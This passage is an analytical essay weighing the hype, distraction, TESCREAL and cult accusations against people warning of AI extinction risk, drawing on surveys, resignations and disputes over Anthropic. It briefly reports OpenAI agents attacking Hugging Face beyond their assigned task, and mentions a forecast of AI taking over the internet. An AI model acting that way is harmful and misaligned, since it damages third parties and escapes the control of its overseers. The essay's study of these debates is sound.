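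The best test would be an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from the market's overall movement. Nobody could run one on Anthropic while it had no listed shares, so September's fall in AI stocks settled little. Private investment is not much more informative. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer. But their explanation is still simpler, and nobody making the hype accusation has yet shown that a warning raised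 a company's value.

### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. Their reply hardly depends on the signatories' motives. They accepted that AI might some day wipe out humanity but denied that preventing this was a global priority, because a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the critics argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, they should first deal with the harms AI was already doing, such as worsening inequality and helping governments and companies to limit people's freedom. The critics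 added that this work would be good practice, since a society that cannot manage today's AI is unlikely to manage a much more powerful one.

Lazar and colleagues also worried that focusing on rogue AI would worsen a more likely danger. They argued that people using AI could do great harm well before an AI could do so alone, and that the companies best placed to gather power were asking for rules that would give them more.

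They assumed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need an unpredictable scientific advance. That was a fair guess in May 2023, but it no longer describes Amodei, whose forecast of an internet takeover covers only 6 to 12 months. Someone who believes this has good reason to treat the danger as urgent, but must then answer the demand to stop building AI.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the accusation again in September 2026. She told the Associated Press that the debate had returned to existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", and pointed out that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. She thinks companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare, uncontrolled hacking or the environmental cost of data centres. Her complaint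 is weaker on hacking, because Amodei's essay used the attack on Hugging Face as a main reason for slowing down, so the extinction warning drew attention to a present harm. It is stronger on military AI, because warnings about AI escaping human control barely cover the harm done by AI that follows a commander's orders.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees the same problem inside Anthropic. She says its safety policy has focused from the start on future catastrophes and neglected the harm current chatbots do, including through ordinary errors. Because a company has limited safety staff, it can be distracted in this way even if the public worries about present and future harms at the same time.

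The best experiments on the subject concern the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter.

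| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. If extinction headlines distracted people, the last three rows should show clear falls. The only one is the drop of 0.42 in how much immediate harms would matter, which narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely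 to cause immediate harms.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about how editors and legislators respond. Participants could rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. The participants also saw five headlines once, not three years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

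The evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while extinction was in the news. This rules out a collapse of interest in present harms, but interest might still have grown faster without the extinction debate. To find out, someone would have to compare, for instance, how committees with and without extinction on their agenda spent their time.

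### Early statements and resignations

The blogger Scott Alexander calls all of these accusations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence for the first is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. But it does not refute Serazio's argument, because a company can profit from a fear it did not invent.

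The early statements are better evidence about individuals. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion about the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it. The transcript runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei had no job in technology. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. The 2026 essay therefore continues a line of thought that is at least nine years old. The transcript shows that his concern came before any stake in Anthropic, so he very probably did not make up the danger to sell shares, though he could still be biased.

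Alexander's third argument works only against the claim that the warnings are a deliberate plot. Telling customers, insurers and regulators that your product may kill everyone does seem a poor way to sell it, but companies sometimes adopt poor strategies, and the warnings could also promote the product without anyone intending it.

Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity than making a statement because the person gives something up. Economists call an act a costly signal if an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, replies that Coxon would most likely have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.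 Karpf thinks people like Coxon mean what they say, but that the rest of us should not believe them, partly because he considers their community a kind of cult.

His reply does show that Coxon gave up less by quitting, though the difference is smaller than it may seem. A new job would replace his Anthropic salary, but not his shares, unless the new employer paid far more than a safety nonprofit normally would. Fame might be worth something to him as well, but someone who cared only about money could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then resigned. The departures of Coxon and Kokotajlo are therefore strong evidence that they were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Among thousands of employees with differing views, a few will be worried enough to leave even if the typical employee's view is correct, and the public hears mainly from those few.

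Chief executives have not sent a comparable signal. Amodei could send one by having Anthropic stop training new models while its competitors continued. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits the company to bringing in outside evaluators but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. This condition fits Amodei's stated view that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse, but an executive who never meant to stop would say the same thing.

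### Safety advocates against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The center also organised the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed.

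According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center charged that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge matches Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. The second matters most for judging Anthropic's sincerity, because a promise to pause alone was the nearest thing the company had to a costly signal.

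*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening. They include Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who have warned about extinction for years, but also the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Émile Torres, who fiercely criticizes the AI safety movement, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that they "disagree on almost everything". The statement's wording helps to unite them because it objects to lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an open-source developer can take to mean rules against open models and a safety advocate can take to mean rules that are too weak.

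The warnings are hard to explain as one coordinated campaign, because some of its supposed members tried to embarrass its richest company just before its share offering. They also disagree about more than that one statement. In October, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposed the view that careful companies must stop unilaterally and that their worried employees must resign. He feared that without a global pause, this would leave less careful companies in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably stop. Both men want a global pause, but they disagree about whether Anthropic's safety researchers should be working there.

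The signatories have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models. Safety nonprofits also need to show donors that they are independent of the companies they criticise. Readers can still check all three charges against the prospectus, the February policy and the lobbying record.

The statement also exposes a weakness in the hype accusation. It described Anthropic to investors as racing to build superintelligence, a highly flattering account of the company's technical ambitions. By Serazio's reasoning, this was an advertisement too, "intentional or not". But if an attack on a company's safety record advertises the company as effectively as its own warnings do, we cannot infer the motive for a warning from its advertising value.

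## The TESCREAL and cult accusations

Some critics accept that the people warning about extinction are sincere, but think an ideology has shaped what they expect from the future. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, named this ideology TESCREAL in 2023. The acronym covers seven movements, which the essayist Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

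- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
- Extropianism is the belief that humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that people will build a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.
- Cosmism is so close to extropianism that Brennan treats the two as near-synonyms.
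- Rationalism here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, not the philosophical tradition of Descartes.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to improve the world as much as possible.
- Longtermism is the belief that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres published their full argument in *First Monday* in April 2024. They ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind much of this effort come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. On their account, transhumanists kept the hope of a superior humanity but looked to technology to produce it, and the later movements inherited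 many of the same members and the same vision of utopia. They argue that people who hold this vision race to build AGI because they expect it to bring utopia about.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's paper and notes that many of the organisations racing to build AGI say they want it to be "safe". Gebru and Torres think this language helps these organisations evade accountability for the harm their systems do now. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so researchers should build tools with defined tasks.

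Coxon's lost shares do not rebut Gebru and Torres, whose charge is not one of greed or lying. Someone who believes in a coming utopia might give up a fortune for it.

### What the bundle can explain

The TESCREAL movements do have some roots in eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But people can use an idea without sharing the purposes of those who first held it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and calculating a correlation today doesn't make a medical researcher a eugenicist. Effective altruism has a weaker link to eugenics than transhumanism does, since it grew largely out of moral philosophers' arguments about charity. To show that eugenic ideas survive in AI work, a critic needs evidence about people working on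 AI now, such as discriminatory views that affect what they build. Gebru and Torres do say that such attitudes remain widespread, and that claim matters more than the historical links.

There is good evidence that the ideology influenced some people building AGI, such as Amodei, who was debating superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013. It is harder to show that the ideology drives the race, because competition and money would also drive it. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of laboratories. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If that is accurate, the person most worried about superintelligence was trying to prevent a race, while a colleague with ordinary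 business aims pressed ahead. The ideology may still have persuaded both of them that AGI was possible and worth building.

Yudkowsky and Andreessen are a harder case for the theory, since Gebru and Torres place both in the bundle even though they disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that delaying it will cost lives. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, responds that the "boosters" and "doomers" have common origins in the bundle. Brennan partly agrees, and says both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to a medieval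 peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech.

The TESCREAL bundle may explain why people in Silicon Valley talk about AI as the most important event in history, but it cannot explain why some of them want to stop it and others want to speed it up. Similarly, belief in liberal democracy helps explain why Americans hold elections, but not why someone votes Republican. Because the theory fits both positions on AI equally well, it gives us no reason to think either is mistaken.

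Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed, as if anyone who accepted one of the seven beliefs accepted them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh go further and call the theory conspiratorial. That would be fair if Gebru and Torres's argument depended on the seven movements coordinating in secret, but movements can share members and assumptions without a secret plan. Some of the overlap is open. For a time, Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList", though he may have been teasing his critics.

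Torres argues that the ideology is dangerous because longtermists could justify sacrificing people alive today for trillions who might live later. Brennan replies that Torres's evidence consists largely of thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person would be better than putting specks of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Moral philosophers routinely discuss repugnant cases like this, and Brennan finds little sign that anyone has acted on these. Torres could point to Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do terrible things.

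Brennan also says that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. Whether that is right depends on how likely extinction is. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an average of 800 million deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations. Andrew Ng's hypothetical figure of 1 in 10 million over a century amounts to an average of 800 deaths, far fewer than malaria causes in a year. Someone who accepted Ng's figure would put AI first only if they gave enormous weight to people not yet born. So people who think the danger is remote need longtermism to justify putting AI first, but most of those giving the warnings don't, because they think the danger is fairly likely.

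The accusation that safety language is used to avoid accountability is plausible for some companies, but it does not fit everyone in the TESCREAL bundle. The safety advocates behind SB 1047, for instance, warned of extinction to argue that AI developers should be more accountable.

The engineering argument is the strongest, and it does not depend on the history of eugenics. A hospital can test software that looks for tumours on X-rays by giving it thousands of images with known diagnoses. Testers have no comparable set of cases for a system that can write code, give advice and run other programs, because they cannot anticipate everything people will ask of it or everything it will do unasked. For instance, testing OpenAI's agents on their assigned task could easily have missed that they would attack Hugging Face. Evaluators can still usefully look for particular dangers, such as skill at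 hacking, but finding none does not show that the system is safe. People who fear extinction make much the same argument, but they usually want better tests or a pause, while Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up the goal of building such general systems.

Even this difference narrows on policy. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for backing a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that kept developing AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. Brennan asks how Torres's own moratorium would work without some threat of force. Torres and Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction, both signed the November statement against Anthropic. They can agree about the company without agreeing about why AGI is dangerous, which suggests that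 someone can reject the whole TESCREAL outlook and still want AGI stopped.

### The claim that the worried are a cult

Karpf makes the cult accusation most forcefully, in a post published two days after Coxon resigned. He says that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. But he writes that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, whose members "have all talked themselves into the same extreme belief structures and conclusions". He argues that their careers, fortunes and romantic relationships are tied to the community, and that they have built their identities around being more rational than other people. He has joked that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood.

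If Karpf is right, Hubinger's agreement with Coxon adds very little to Coxon's warning, because they are not independent witnesses. Karpf does not say that this makes AI safe, and he favours slowing the industry by opposing new data centres. He fears that companies will make everything worse by rushing towards a future that never arrives.

Karpf credits the word "cult" to Cal Newport, a computer scientist who, he says, made the point in the *New York Times* that week. Newport's article appeared on 5 September, three days before Coxon's resignation, so Newport was not reacting to it. Matt Stoller wrote that AI executives "engineered" the panic, whereas in Karpf's account the believers frightened themselves and the executives could be as frightened as anyone. Stoller and Karpf could both be partly right if executives exploit a fear that their employees sincerely hold, but evidence that the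 employees are sincere supports only Karpf's account.

"Cult" is an insult, but it also describes a closed group, and a group can be odd without being closed. We would expect a closed group to punish doubters and be hard to leave, and we would expect few outsiders who know the subject to share its belief.

The evidence on whether the group punishes dissent is mixed. Members argue in public about important questions, including whether safety researchers should work at Anthropic. They also combine beliefs in different ways. Brennan describes people who work on preventing pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary for malaria nets, and others who accept the danger from AI but reject the population ethics that often goes with it. Estimates of the danger vary too. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about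 50%, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. But a group that tolerates disagreement between 50% and 80% might be less welcoming to someone whose estimate is 0.1%.

Torres, who left longtermism and became its best-known critic, has received death threats and harassment. Brennan condemns the threats and replies that no thinker in these movements supports them. If even one person in ten thousand thinks threats are acceptable, Brennan says, any prominent critic will get some. That is a reasonable defence of everyone else, but it doesn't cover quieter penalties, such as losing a grant or not being invited back, which would discourage far more people than threats from strangers.

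Karpf's observation about careers and relationships mostly concerns how hard it is to leave. Someone who works for a safety nonprofit, lives with other rationalists and then decides that AI is harmless could lose both their job and their home. A priest or an army officer who loses faith in the institution can face the same losses, so being hard to leave does not by itself make a group a cult. But it may lead some members to keep their doubts to themselves, so fewer people in the community may believe than appear to.

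Karpf also infers from the community's high opinion of itself that its members don't want governments to regulate AI. He says they think the industry should do it, or at most that wise industry leaders should reach agreements for governments to enforce. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is evidence against the broad version of this claim. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for binding rules, and one of them, the AI researcher John Schulman, hoped the laboratories would start before the government got involved. Still, people who trusted only the industry would be unlikely to start by appealing to the government. The statement does not show how many of the signatories are rationalists.

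### What other AI researchers believe

Some people outside the rationalist community hold the belief too. Hinton and Bengio do, and they became famous for their research on neural networks, not through the rationalists. Alexander writes that Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. But two people could be exceptions, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees.

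The 2024 survey that Alexander cites is better evidence because it covers a whole profession. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording covers more than extinction, so someone who expects humans to survive comfortably but never again control their future could also answer 10%.

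Small changes in the question affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, another about the same outcome from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and a third about AI advances within the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance of 10% or higher. On the first version the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up. "Over half said at least 10%" and "the typical researcher said 5%" can therefore both accurately summarize very similar surveys.

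About 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 round responded, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the other rounds as very similar in method. Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. If those who would give 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, and made up half of the respondents, they would be only a quarter of all the researchers invited. That would still be a large number of people outside any one community. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also found that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates, although nobody can check how worried the non-respondents were.

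Self-selection can distort such figures badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event about the danger answered a similar question. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical even of those interested in AI. A survey of conference authors avoids the worst of this bias because the researchers chose whom to invite.

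Other critics say that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. When a team at University College London asked researchers what worried them most, only 3% named an existential threat from AI, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and worry more about something nearly certain. Together they suggest that many AI researchers take the danger seriously when asked about it but do not think of it first.

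Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. They could have reasons other than extinction, such as misuse or job losses.

These surveys make it very hard to maintain that only members of a closed group take extinction seriously, but they do not show that each researcher reached the view alone. The 2023 and 2024 rounds followed worldwide newspaper coverage of the extinction statement, and some respondents had no doubt read Yudkowsky or people he influenced. A belief can spread from a small community to a profession because the arguments are good or because they are frightening, and a survey of conclusions cannot distinguish the two. To do that, researchers would have to say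 which arguments persuaded them, and others would have to examine those arguments.

### Who spreads the accusation

Some people who promote the cult accusation also have interests of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, studied how the accusation spread on X after Coxon resigned. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts criticising people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, as well as criticism of METR. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each rose sharply right after the resignation.

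Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political groups working for them. The network included Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm a16z, and *All-In*, the podcast on which Sacks and his co-hosts had called the alarm a psyop. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also names frequent posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype.

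Johnston's figures do not establish that anyone coordinated the campaign. Coxon's thread had reached 173 million views by late September, so we would expect a sharp rise in hostile posts even if every critic acted alone. Searching for particular phrases also finds the accounts that use them most, which will tend to be professional advocates, so his sample cannot show what share of all critics have industry ties. To estimate that, he would need a random sample of posts about Coxon, including friendly and neutral ones. Payments or shared instructions would be much better evidence of coordination than timing.

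Johnston is also a participant in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, and he describes the public reaction to Coxon as a major shift in favour of AI safety. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism, and he concludes that the charge of running a messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His argument, like the accusers', is about motives, and the cult accusation could be true even if a16z paid for every post calling effective altruists a cult. Karpf thinks they are a cult, although he wants to halt the data centres that a16z's companies depend on.
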